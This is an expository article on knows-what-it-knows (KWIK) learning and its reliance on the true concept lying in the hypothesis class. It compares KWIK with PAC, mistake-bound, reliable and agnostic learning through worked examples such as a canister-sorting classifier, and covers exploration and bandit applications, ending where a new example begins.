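# Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning and the assumption that the true concept is in the hypothesis class

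## Learning models before 2008 and the assumption of a correct hypothesis

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a theoretical model of machine learning introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner receives questions one at a time and must either answer each one accurately or output "I don't know" (written ⊥), which it may do only a bounded number of times. Some AI safety researchers later took up the model because a machine that asks for help whenever it would otherwise err seems desirable. The accuracy guarantee requires that the rule the learner is trying to find be among the rules it considers. Much of the learning theory of the 1980s has the same requirement, including a 1988 forerunner of KWIK learning that also forbids errors and allows the learner to say "I don't know".

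### A classifier that can call a human

A recycling plant might use a camera to photograph metal canisters on their way to a crusher. Some canisters still hold gas under pressure and would burst. For each photograph, the software must label the canister safe or unsafe, or stop the belt and call a worker. Stopping the belt takes a minute, but a burst canister may injure somebody.

Suppose the software labels 99% of canisters correctly. At 2,000 canisters a day, it mislabels about 20. If a dangerous type makes up 1% of the stream, those errors could include every canister of that type, and all of them would be crushed. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a similar problem in medicine. A general practitioner with an ambiguous case can diagnose and act, which occasionally ends in catastrophe, or refer the patient to a specialist, which almost certainly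 takes time and money.

In a simplified version of the plant, the software reduces each photograph to one number, the canister's length in whole centimetres, from 1 to 15. The designers believe that long canisters hold gas and short ones do not, but they don't know the cutoff length. So they give the learner 16 candidate rules of the form "unsafe if the length is at least k", with k running from 1 to 16 (the last rule labels every canister safe). This set of rules is the hypothesis class, H, and each rule in it is a hypothesis. The target, or true concept, is the rule that actually separates the canisters that burst from those that don't.

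If the target is "unsafe from 10 cm up", it belongs to H, and the problem is realizable. Suppose the plant also receives gas cartridges 3 cm long, which burst too. The target becomes "unsafe at 3 cm and from 10 cm up", which no single threshold can represent. The target now lies outside H, and the problem is misspecified. A guarantee is called agnostic if it does not assume realizability.

The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every label so far. If a worker has confirmed that a 7 cm canister was safe and an 11 cm one unsafe, it contains the four hypotheses with k equal to 8, 9, 10 or 11. Inputs are adversarial if they may come in any order, even one that an opponent picks with full knowledge of the learner's past behaviour. This matters even if nobody at the plant is malicious, because a change of supplier can produce a run of canisters unlike any the software has processed.

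### PAC learning

KWIK learning combines features of two older models. It takes its accuracy and confidence parameters from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, and its adversarial inputs from the mistake-bound model, which followed a few years later.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains PAC learning with the example of a child looking through a picture book while an adult says which animals are dogs. Formally, the learner receives examples drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, each labeled by the target concept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a hypothesis that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of future inputs from the same distribution. The δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, and the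 ε allows for rare inputs that the sample may have missed. The model also assumes that the target belongs to a class the learner knows.

For a finite class there is a simple recipe: output any hypothesis that fits all the examples. The number of examples that suffices is

m = (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

With the 16 thresholds, an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives 738 canisters. In the proof, a hypothesis with an error rate above ε agrees with all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

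That calculation does not require the target to be in H. Realizability guarantees that some hypothesis fits the sample, so the learner has something to output. With 3 cm cartridges on the belt, a large sample will probably include a 3 cm canister labeled "unsafe" and a 5 cm one labeled "safe", and then no threshold fits. If the cartridges are so rare that the sample contains none, some threshold may still fit, and the bound on its error rate still holds. A wrong class is therefore fairly harmless here for somebody who cares only about the error rate, but the threshold may still label a rare cartridge "safe" and endanger the worker beside the crusher.

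The guarantee also no longer holds when the distribution changes. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. More recently, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that the statistical, average-case approach is to blame for unsound deductive reasoning in the AI systems of the time. Other explanations are possible, but deduction is a good example of a task where a low error rate is the wrong goal, because a single invalid step invalidates a proof.

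### The mistake-bound model

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, did not assume that inputs are drawn from a probability distribution. Learning takes place in a sequence of trials, with no separate training phase. In each trial the learner receives an input, predicts 0 or 1, and then finds out whether the prediction was right. An adversary may choose the inputs and their order. The learner is judged by the largest number of mistakes it can make over a run of any length.

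The basic method is the halving algorithm. It keeps the version space as a list and predicts whatever the majority of the list predicts. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses on the list were also wrong, and the algorithm removes them. If the target is on the list at the start, it is never removed, so the list can't shrink below one hypothesis and the algorithm makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes. For the 16 thresholds, the limit is four mistakes. An 8 cm canister splits the list eight against eight, so a wrong prediction leaves eight hypotheses, and three more mistakes leave one.

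The argument here depends more on realizability. If a 3 cm canister turns out to be unsafe, only the thresholds 1, 2 and 3 remain, and a safe 5 cm canister then removes all three. The list is now empty, so the algorithm cannot make a prediction. Littlestone's proof assumes that the target function is in the initial class, which rules this case out.

The bound does not limit when the mistakes occur. Littlestone points out that an adversary could repeat a single input arbitrarily many times before switching to inputs the learner does not yet answer correctly. A learner that makes at most four mistakes in its lifetime could therefore make the fourth after ten years without an error, on the largest canister of the decade.

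Littlestone also found, for any finite class, the exact number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case. It equals the height of the largest complete tree in which each node is an input on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. An adversary can walk down this tree, declaring every prediction wrong. The number is sometimes far below log₂ |H|. For example, if each hypothesis outputs 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, however many points there are. For an infinite class, the number can be infinite. If the camera measured length with unlimited precision, an adversary could keep splitting the remaining interval of possible thresholds forever, although the same problem is easy in the PAC model.

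A learner designed for the worst order of examples can make more mistakes on ordinary data. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval* (2026) compares a worst-case optimal learner for intervals on a line with a simpler one that predicts 0 until it sees a positive example. At the sizes compared, the simpler learner makes one more mistake in the worst case. On random sequences over 4,095 points, however, it averaged 8.04 mistakes, while the optimal learner averaged 10.96.

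### Reliable and probably useful learning

Neither model lets the learner decline to answer. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, kept Valiant's random examples but asked for a program with three possible outputs, "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". They call a learning algorithm reliable if its program is correct whenever it outputs "Yes" or "No". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this requirement, so they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program output "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Later authors call the combination reliable and probably useful learning, or RPU learning.

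Their method keeps the whole version space and answers only when every hypothesis in it gives the same label. In the conveyor belt example, when thresholds from 8 to 11 cm are still possible, the program labels everything up to 7 cm safe and everything from 11 cm up unsafe, and outputs "I don't know" at 8, 9 and 10 cm.

There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn arbitrary Boolean circuits from examples alone, so Rivest and Sloan let a teacher break a complicated concept into simple pieces and teach one piece per round. Their example is a simplified version of the American tax authorities' definition of a dependent, written as a seven-line program in which each line joins two earlier items by "and" or "or". In later rounds the learner does not see the true values of the earlier pieces, only its own computed values, which may be wrong. So for each piece it keeps a list of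 every formula that fits the examples. It discards any training example on which the formulas in an earlier list disagree, and learns the next piece from the rest. The finished program outputs "I don't know" whenever the formulas in one of the lists disagree, as they might for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. The learner can then ask the teacher for more examples of the piece whose formulas disagreed.

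The whole argument depends on the true formula being on the list, so that when all the formulas on the list agree, their common value must be the true one. Rivest and Sloan could safely assume this, since their teacher had built the concept out of pieces of a known form. They remark in the same paper that induction never brings complete certainty, which is in some tension with a program that must never err. It seems the two can be reconciled by reading the reliability as certainty given the list. If a 3 cm cartridge is put on the belt, all four surviving thresholds label it safe, and so does the program, with no "I don't know". This is a confident error, a wrong prediction where the learner could have output ⊥. In PAC learning, a cartridge too rare to turn up in training did little damage to the guarantee, but a single error breaks a guarantee of no errors.

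Reliable learning can require far more examples than ordinary PAC learning, even when the class contains the true concept. Kivinen (1995), in *Learning reliably and with one-sided error*, proved that no polynomial number of examples suffices for RPU learning of monotone conjunctions, which are rules of the form "unsafe if features A, C and F are all present". For rectangles in two or more dimensions, no finite number suffices. An ordinary PAC learner can learn rectangles in the plane by outputting the tightest rectangle around the positive examples. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) show that (4/ε) ln (4/δ) examples are enough, or about 2,400 for an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99%.

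Suppose the camera measures width as well as length, both exactly, and the unsafe canisters fill a rectangle in the plane of the two measurements. Suppose also that the safe canisters all lie on a downward-sloping line beyond the rectangle's upper right corner, so that longer ones are always narrower. For any safe canister the learner has not yet seen, the rectangle can be stretched until its upper right corner just reaches that canister's point. Every other point on the line is either longer or wider, so the stretched rectangle contains none of the safe canisters seen so far. It fits all the data, so a reliable learner has to output "I don't know". If canisters can fall anywhere on the line, this happens with almost every new one, no matter how many came before, while the PAC learner guesses "safe" and is right.

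Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, found that RPU learning needs many examples even under the uniform distribution. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, describe the number as exponential and say Kivinen's results led the field to abandon RPU learning by the early 1990s (it returned much later under the name of perfect selective classification). They also compare rates for linear classifiers, which split the space with a flat boundary, on inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. PAC learning needs on the order of d/ε examples, while RPU learning needs on the order of (1/ε)^((d+1)/2), leaving out factors that depend on d. In ten dimensions with ε at 0.1, the first expression is 100 and the second is about 316,000. Most of the gap closes if the learner can also ask which of two inputs lies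 further towards the positive side, but this requires a source of comparisons as well as labels.

### What agnostic learning gave up

RPU learning tightened the guarantee but still assumed a correct hypothesis. Another line of work dropped that assumption and accepted a weaker guarantee. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) built on a decision-theoretic model that David Haussler published in 1992. They chose the word "agnostic" because the algorithm's designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple or succinct explanation.

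Without the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the target concept, a definition of learning can't sensibly require the learner to get close to the target, so it needs another standard. Kearns and colleagues compare the learner's hypothesis with a "touchstone" class T, often the hypothesis class itself. Let opt(T) be the lowest expected loss that any member of T achieves, where the loss could be the rate of wrong labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a hypothesis whose expected loss is at most opt(T) + ε. More data reduces ε but not opt(T), and Kearns and colleagues warn at the outset that even the best approximation in the class may have significant error.

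Suppose 4% of the canisters on the belt are 3 cm cartridges, and the best available threshold is still 10 cm. Then opt(T) is 0.04. With unlimited data, an agnostic learner reaches a 4% error rate and meets its guarantee, but sends every cartridge to the crusher. The definition compares the learner only with the best rule in the class, and doesn't limit how often that rule is wrong or on which inputs.

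Kearns and colleagues showed that agnostic learning, despite its weaker guarantee, is at least as hard as PAC learning when a malicious adversary corrupts some of the examples. They also gave evidence that no efficient algorithm can agnostically learn even simple conjunctions. They still assumed that examples are independent, so their guarantee does not cover adversarial inputs.

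## The KWIK framework, 2008 to 2011

A program that acts in the world partly determines which examples it sees next. A delivery robot that always takes the same corridor collects no data on the others, so its examples are not the independent draws from a fixed distribution that PAC learning and agnostic learning both require. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) designed the KWIK framework for such learners. They were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

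### Why an exploring agent has to track what it has learned

The framework grew out of algorithms such as Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. Rmax operates in a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent doesn't know these probabilities at first, so it estimates them by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It treats an estimate as known once a statistical bound shows that it is accurate enough. The agent plans as if actions with unknown probabilities gave the highest possible reward, which leads it to try them.

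Li and colleagues noticed that several reinforcement learning algorithms with good guarantees relied on this division into known and unknown. They defined KWIK learning to capture the property of the learning component that made those guarantees possible.

They illustrate the need for this with a small navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from a source to a sink by one of three routes. Each edge of the graph carries a vector of three binary numbers, which the agent can see. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector with a fixed weight vector w = [1, 2, 0], which the agent can't see. For example, an edge with the vector [0, 1, 1] costs 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. The agent observes an edge's cost only when it crosses that edge. All three routes include four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1] and differ in the rest.

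| Route | Other edges | True cost | Least-squares estimate after one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(For the bottom route Li and colleagues print 15 in one place and 14 in another. The edges add up to 14.)

The agent tries the middle route first because it has the fewest edges. It observes a cost of 3 for [1, 1, 1] four times and a cost of 1 for [1, 0, 0]. These observations do not determine the weights, because any vector with a first entry of 1 and two other entries that add up to 2 fits them perfectly. A natural choice for least-squares regression is [1, 1, 1]. With those weights the middle route seems to have the lowest cost, so the agent takes it again. Each further trip confirms the estimates for the edges on the middle route and produces no data about the other edges, so the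 agent never finds the route with a cost of 12.

A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the observations instead of committing to one weight vector. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are. The vector [0, 0, 0] has a cost of zero. The bottom route therefore costs exactly 14, and the agent can rule it out without taking it. But no combination of the observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so its cost is still unknown. The agent provisionally sets it to zero, which gives the top route an estimated cost of 12, and takes that route on the second trip. There it finds that the cost is zero. It now has three linearly independent vectors, which is enough to solve for w and predict every cost.

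Every time this agent takes a route that is not the lowest-cost one, it observes at least one vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. At most three vectors can be linearly independent in three dimensions, so the agent can take such a route at most three times. The calculation for the bottom route relies on realizability, because the subtraction is valid only if a single weight vector determines every cost.

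### The protocol and its two requirements

The learner and the environment both start with the hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment picks a target from H and keeps it hidden. The following steps then repeat:

1. The environment picks an input x, in any way it likes.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or ⊥.
3. If the learner output ⊥, it receives an observation of the correct output y.
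4. If the learner made a prediction, it receives nothing. If the prediction differs from y by more than ε, the whole run counts as a failure.

The observation in step 3 may be y itself or y plus random noise that averages zero. If y is a probability, the observation may instead be a 0 or 1 that is 1 with probability y.

A class is KWIK-learnable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, some algorithm keeps every prediction within ε of the target's output and outputs ⊥ at most B(ε, δ) times over the entire run. This limit, called the KWIK bound, must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, such as the number of variables. Li and colleagues described a polynomial bound as the ideal in 2008 and had made it part of the definition by 2011. The accuracy requirement assumes that the target is in H, but the 2008 definition required the limit on ⊥ to hold even if the target isn't in H.

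In KWIK learning, ε is the most by which any single prediction may miss, whereas in PAC learning it is the fraction of inputs on which the learner may be wrong. If the software at the recycling plant codes "safe" as 0 and "unsafe" as 1, a wrong label misses by 1, so any ε below 1 rules it out. The δ is the allowed probability that even one prediction in the whole run is inaccurate. It is needed because noisy observations can be misleading by chance. If observations are exact, an algorithm can meet both requirements with certainty.

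Step 4 also distinguishes KWIK learning from the mistake-bound model, in which the learner always finds out whether its prediction was right. A KWIK learner gets no feedback on its predictions, so it can't discover and correct its errors. Similarly, an agent that avoids a route because of its predicted cost never observes the actual cost.

Other online models let a learner skip inputs or ask for labels, but they tolerate mistakes. In selective sampling, the learner requests labels at random with a changing probability, and the theory limits the expected number of mistakes and requests. Li and colleagues point out that such an algorithm can't serve as a KWIK learner without changes, since a KWIK learner must, with high probability, never make a mistake. In the apple-tasting model, the learner sees the correct label only after it predicts one particular label, as if the plant's workers opened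 only the canisters that the software had called unsafe. The software would have to call a canister unsafe, perhaps wrongly, to learn its label, whereas a KWIK learner can output ⊥ to request the label without making a prediction.

### Memorization and enumeration

The simplest KWIK algorithm stores every answer it receives. It outputs ⊥ the first time an input appears and repeats the stored answer afterwards. If observations are exact, this works for any class on a finite set of inputs X, with a KWIK bound of |X|. For canisters from 1 to 15 cm long, it calls a worker at most 15 times. Because the method never generalizes from one input to another, it doesn't need a correct hypothesis class, but it is useless when most inputs are new.

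The enumeration algorithm does generalize. Like Rivest and Sloan's method, it answers only when the whole version space agrees. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, receives the correct label, and removes every hypothesis that gave a different one. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, and disagreement is impossible once only one is left, so the algorithm outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. This bound holds for inputs in any order, whereas Rivest and Sloan had bounded abstentions only for random examples.

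Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular patrons. A fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner doesn't know at first who plays which role, but sees who has come in and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. With 10 patrons there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible groups, so memorization might need 1,024 observations. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most 89.

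Suppose that only Ana and Ben are in the bar and a fight breaks out. The instigator must be one of these two and the peacemaker one of the eight absent patrons, which leaves 2 × 8 = 16 of the 90 hypotheses. If the evening passes quietly, the other 74 remain. Even before observing any evenings, the owner can predict a quiet one when all 10 patrons are present, because every hypothesis places the peacemaker among them. This prediction is correct as long as the bar has exactly one instigator and one peacemaker.

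### Infinite classes without noise

Neither bound is useful when both the inputs and the hypotheses are infinite, but some infinite classes have enough structure for a small KWIK bound. The navigation problem belongs to one such class, deterministic linear regression, in which the target is a weighted sum of n input variables with fixed weights. The learner keeps a set of linearly independent inputs for which it has seen the answer. It can compute the output for any linear combination of these, and outputs ⊥ for everything else. Each ⊥ adds an independent vector to the set, which can hold at most n, so the KWIK bound is n.

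In another example, the target function gives the distance from any input location to an unknown point in the plane. After one ⊥, the learner has the distance from one location, so the unknown point lies on a circle. A second observation gives another circle, and the two circles usually cross at two places. The learner can't yet tell which of the two is the unknown point, but every location on the line through the first two inputs is equally far from both, so it can output the distance there. For the first input off that line, it outputs ⊥ a third time, and the observed distance identifies the point. The KWIK bound is 3 in the plane and d + 1 in d dimensions.

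Li and colleagues conclude from the example that the algorithm must cope with unhelpful inputs, such as a long series of locations on one line, because the learner does not choose its inputs. They also conclude that the learner can predict accurately on some inputs well before it has identified the target.

Some infinite classes, however, have no finite KWIK bound. One is the class of thresholds over a length that the camera measures with unlimited precision. If a KWIK learner guesses whenever it would have output ⊥, it becomes a mistake-bound learner that makes at most as many mistakes as the KWIK bound. But an adversary can force infinitely many mistakes on these thresholds, so no KWIK algorithm can have a finite bound for them.

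### Learning from noisy observations

The simplest noisy problem has only one input. A biased coin comes up heads with an unknown probability p, and the learner has to estimate p to within ε. It doesn't have to predict individual flips. Each time the learner outputs ⊥, it sees one flip, and after T flips its estimate is the fraction of heads.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, puts the probability of an error above ε at no more than 2e^(−2ε²T). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound of the coin-learning algorithm:

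B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) ln (2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 185 flips after rounding up. After those flips, the learner outputs its estimate forever. Halving ε quadruples the number of flips, whereas making δ a hundred times smaller only raises it to 415. This assumes that the coin's bias stays the same, because the learner receives no more flips after the last ⊥ and can't notice a change.

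Linear regression becomes much harder with noise. Without noise, a learner that has seen n independent inputs can solve for the weights exactly. If the observed outputs include random errors, solving the equations may amplify those errors, so the learner must average over many observations. Strehl and Littman found an algorithm for this problem shortly before the KWIK paper appeared. It predicts with the least-squares estimate only for inputs where two measures of uncertainty are both small.

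One measure, the length of a weight vector, reflects how many earlier observations there are and how close they are to the new input. The algorithm writes the new input as a weighted sum of earlier inputs, then predicts the same weighted sum of their noisy labels. If the learner has seen [1, 0] one hundred times and receives it again, it can give each old label a weight of 1/100. The errors in the labels mostly cancel, and the weight vector has a length of 0.1. If it has seen [1, 0] once, that label has a weight of 1 and its whole error goes into the prediction.

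The other measure covers the part of the new input that lies in directions with little or no data. The hundred observations of [1, 0] do not help predict the output for [0, 1], and more of them would not either. Least-squares regression would still return a number for [0, 1], as it did for the top route in the navigation problem. When either measure is above its threshold, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and receives another noisy observation.

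The KWIK bound of this algorithm is Õ(n³/ε⁴), where the tilde indicates omitted logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of variables, n, multiplies n³/ε⁴ by 8, and halving ε multiplies it by 16. With 3 variables and ε at 0.1, n³/ε⁴ is 270,000, compared with a bound of 3 in the noise-free problem. This is a worst-case limit, and the algorithm may need far fewer observations on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues had no general method for turning a noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that handles noise, and they listed this as an open problem.

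### The price of certainty

Even without noise, a KWIK learner may need far more labels than a mistake-bound learner makes mistakes. The 16 canister thresholds are a mild example. The halving algorithm makes at most four mistakes on them, while the enumeration algorithm's KWIK bound is 15. An adversary can force the learner to output ⊥ 15 times by sending canisters of 15 cm, 14 cm, 13 cm and so on, all unsafe. Each time, exactly one surviving threshold labels the canister safe, so the learner must output ⊥, and the worker's answer removes only that threshold. The halving algorithm would follow the majority of surviving thresholds and correctly predict "unsafe" at least 14 times out of 15.

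The difference can be seen in a game tree like Littlestone's, where each branch from an input is a label that the adversary may reveal. In the mistake-bound model, the learner can predict whichever of the two labels leaves the longer game, so the adversary can force a mistake only by taking the shorter branch. A KWIK learner outputs ⊥ when both labels are possible, because any prediction could be wrong, and the adversary is then free to take the longer branch.

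For two labels and exact observations, two recursive formulas express this. Let V be the version space, and let V₀ and V₁ be what remains of it after the labels 0 and 1 on an input x. The worst-case number of mistakes M and the worst-case number of ⊥ outputs K, each for the best possible learner, are

M(V) = max over x of [1 + min (M(V₀), M(V₁))]

K(V) = max over x of [1 + max (K(V₀), K(V₁))],

where x ranges over the inputs on which V disagrees, and both numbers are zero if there are none. The first formula gives Littlestone's number, the height of the largest complete tree. The second gives the length of the longest path in any tree, even if all the side branches end immediately.

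The two numbers can differ greatly. For the class in which each hypothesis outputs 1 at exactly one point, M is 1. With a thousand points, K is 999, because any point the learner hasn't seen could be the one where the output is 1.

Li and colleagues use conjunctions as their example. Suppose the plant's software records whether each of n features is present or absent in a canister, and the target rule is that a canister is unsafe exactly when it meets every condition on a list, such as "valve present, pressure label absent". A mistake-bound learner can start by requiring every feature to be both present and absent, which is impossible, so it labels every canister safe. Whenever it labels an unsafe canister safe, it deletes the conditions that canister did not meet. It deletes n of the 2n conditions after the first mistake and at least one more after each later mistake, so it makes at most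 n + 1 mistakes.

A KWIK learner can't label everything safe by default. For each of the 2^n combinations of features, there is a conjunction that only that combination satisfies. An adversary can show the combinations one at a time and declare each one safe. Each new combination might be the only dangerous one, or the dangerous one might come later, so the learner has to output ⊥ at least 2^n − 1 times. The 2008 paper gives a smaller figure, on the order of 2^(n/2), which is also exponential. Memorization outputs ⊥ at most 2^n times, so in the worst case the learner gains almost nothing from knowing that the target is a conjunction.

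With 20 features, the mistake-bound learner makes at most 21 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may call a worker 1,048,575 times. At one minute per call, the belt would be stopped for almost two years. But each mistake sends a dangerous canister to the crusher, so the mistake-bound learner isn't obviously better. Kivinen had already shown that reliable learning of conjunctions takes a large number of examples even when they are random, so adversarial inputs aren't the only reason for the many calls. Later work tried to reduce the number of ⊥ outputs by allowing a few mistakes.

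One can in principle calculate the longest path for a given finite class, but Li and colleagues knew of no general measure of a class's "dimension" that would give KWIK bounds. Much of their paper is therefore a catalogue of individual KWIK-learnable classes, along with ways to build larger learners from smaller ones.

### Combining learners

The union algorithm is for a designer who has several candidate classes and doesn't know which one contains the target. It runs a separate KWIK learner for each class. If all the remaining learners make the same prediction, the algorithm outputs it. If any of them outputs ⊥, or two of them disagree, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and obtains the correct answer. It passes this answer to the learners that abstained and removes those that predicted incorrectly.

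For k classes with KWIK bounds B₁ to B_k and exact observations, the union has a bound of B₁ + … + B_k + (k − 1). The learners' own ⊥ outputs cause at most B₁ + … + B_k abstentions. Every other abstention comes from a disagreement between learners. Each disagreement removes at least one learner, so at most k − 1 can occur before only one learner is left.

In one example, the target is either the distance |x − c| from an unknown number c or a straight line mx + b. The first two inputs are 2 and 8, and both learners output ⊥ for each. The answers are 2 and 4, which only c = 4 fits in the distance class and only the line with slope 1/3 and intercept 4/3 fits in the other. For a third input of 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the line learner predicts 5/3. The union algorithm therefore outputs ⊥ again, receives the answer 3, and removes the line learner. It has now output ⊥ three times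 out of a possible five. A designer can use this method to enlarge H, which makes realizability more plausible but leads to more abstentions. The target must still be in one of the k classes.

Several learners can also each learn a different part of a problem, as in Rmax. Each combination of state, action and next state has one unknown probability, which a coin learner can estimate. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 such probabilities. If each learner may fail with probability δ/400, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the coin-learning formula then gives 485 as the number of observations needed for each probability. One try of an action in a state provides an observation for all 10 possible next states, so the agent needs at most 40 × 485 = 19,400 informative tries. A realistic problem may well require a smaller ε, because errors in the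 estimated probabilities accumulate when the agent plans many steps ahead.

### From KWIK learners to efficient exploration

A KWIK bound ensures that an exploring agent follows a clearly inferior policy for only a polynomial number of steps. If the agent's plan stays among states and actions whose outcomes the learner can predict, those predictions are accurate, so the plan is close to the best one available. Otherwise, the plan has a reasonable chance of reaching something unknown, where the agent uses up one of a limited number of ⊥ outputs and gains an observation. This argument doesn't depend on the table of separate probabilities that Rmax uses, so a different KWIK learner, such as one for noisy linear regression, can replace the table when there are too many states to count visits to each one.

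Allowing adversarial inputs matters here even without an opponent, because the states an agent visits depend on its earlier predictions in complicated ways. A guarantee that covers every input sequence also covers the ones the agent encounters.

In 2010 Li and Littman extended the approach to agents that don't build a model of their environment. Such an agent directly estimates how much future reward an action will bring, using a function with relatively few parameters. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Li and Littman reduced this problem to KWIK regression, so an efficient KWIK learner for the regression problem yields an agent that explores efficiently.

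In these algorithms, ⊥ has almost the opposite effect from the one it has at the recycling plant, where it stops the belt until a worker has looked at the canister. In Rmax, ⊥ makes an action more attractive, so the agent tries it. The learning guarantee is the same in both cases, but it doesn't determine how the surrounding system responds to an "I don't know". Trying unknown actions is sensible in a simulated maze but could be disastrous with pressurised canisters.

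### Bandit problems with many states and actions

Abernethy, Amin and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning*, also applied the framework to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's payoff. In their version, each round begins with a state, and there may be infinitely many states and actions. For example, a search engine sees a user's characteristics and chooses an advertisement. The payoff is a function of the state and the action, plus noise, and the function belongs to a class that the learner knows. The aim is to have no regret, meaning that the average difference between the best available payoff and the chosen action's payoff goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

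Abernethy and colleagues' method needs a KWIK learner for the class of payoff functions and an optimizer that can find a nearly best action for one fixed state by testing various actions. In the real problem the state changes after every action, so the optimizer can't test several advertisements on the same user. Instead, the KWIK learner predicts the payoff of each action the optimizer proposes until the optimizer settles on one, which the algorithm then takes. If the KWIK learner outputs ⊥ for a proposed action, the algorithm stops optimizing, takes that action, and passes the observed payoff to the KWIK learner.

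This works only because a KWIK learner needs no feedback on its predictions. In a single round, the optimizer may test hundreds of actions that the algorithm never takes, so nobody observes their payoffs.

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a round that ends in ⊥ costs at most 1, and there are at most B(ε, δ) such rounds. In the other rounds, the chosen action is within ε of the best. The KWIK learner may also fail altogether, with probability at most δ, and then the average loss is at most 1. The average regret is therefore at most

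B(ε, δ)/T + ε + δ.

With a KWIK bound of 10,000, a million rounds, and ε and δ both at 0.01, this comes to 0.03. To drive the average regret to zero, the algorithm has to reduce ε and δ over time, which increases the KWIK bound. If the bound grows as 1/ε⁴, as it does for noisy linear regression, the average regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/5), so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds.

In the main example of Abernethy and colleagues, d features describe the user and another d describe the advertisement. Each pair of one user feature and one advertisement feature contributes to the payoff with its own unknown weight. For example, an advertisement for an expensive cleaning service might do well in a rich neighbourhood, unless the service doesn't operate in that city. The payoff is linear in the d² products of features, so the algorithm for noisy linear regression applies. With 10 features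 on each side, there are n = 100 variables, and n³/ε⁴ is 10 billion for ε = 0.1. The guarantee is polynomial, but it may become informative only after more rounds than most applications will have.

KWIK learning is demanding, but Abernethy and colleagues proved that the next strongest standard model, no-regret supervised learning, can't replace it in general. In that model, the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, and its average error goes to zero. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is a class of payoff functions that has an efficient no-regret learner and an optimizer for fixed states, but no polynomial-time algorithm with no regret for the bandit problem, even if the states arrive uniformly at random. PAC learnability, a weaker assumption, can't replace KWIK learning in general either, but a particular bandit problem may still have a good algorithm of its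 own.

They also considered actions that become available over time, as when new advertisers join a search engine. Each action then has its own unknown payoff function, and a reduction to KWIK learning still works if new actions arrive more slowly than new rounds. If they arrive as fast as the rounds, no algorithm can succeed in general. As of 2013, noisy linear regression was the richest problem with a known KWIK algorithm, which limited the payoff functions these reductions could handle.

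## What fails and what holds when the true concept is missing

The exploration and bandit results all assume that the target is in H. In the 2011 journal version of the KWIK paper, a learner has to be accurate only if the target is in H, but the limit on ⊥ outputs applies even if it isn't. So a KWIK learner with the wrong class still stops outputting ⊥ eventually, and after that it answers every question with no guarantee that the answers are right.

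In 2008, Li and colleagues assumed that the environment chooses the target from H. They added in an aside that the limit on how often the learner outputs ⊥ should hold even when the target is outside H, "although, obviously, outputs need not be accurate". Balsubramani repeats the 2011 paper's point that banning errors makes no sense without realizability. He suggests relaxing the ban in that case, but notes that most known results assume realizability.

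Li and colleagues could instead have kept the ban on errors and dropped the limit on ⊥. That would be worse for an exploring agent, which never gets much reward if it never stops exploring. At the recycling plant, though, stopping the belt too often is better than crushing a gas cartridge. Their definition suits the purpose they had in mind, but its priorities seem to be the reverse of what a safety device needs.

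Except where a source is named, the worked examples and short proofs below are original derivations, not published results.

### A bar with two peacemakers

In the bar example, a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. With three patrons, A, B and C, the class H has six rules, one for each way to assign the two roles. AB is the rule that A starts fights and B prevents them.

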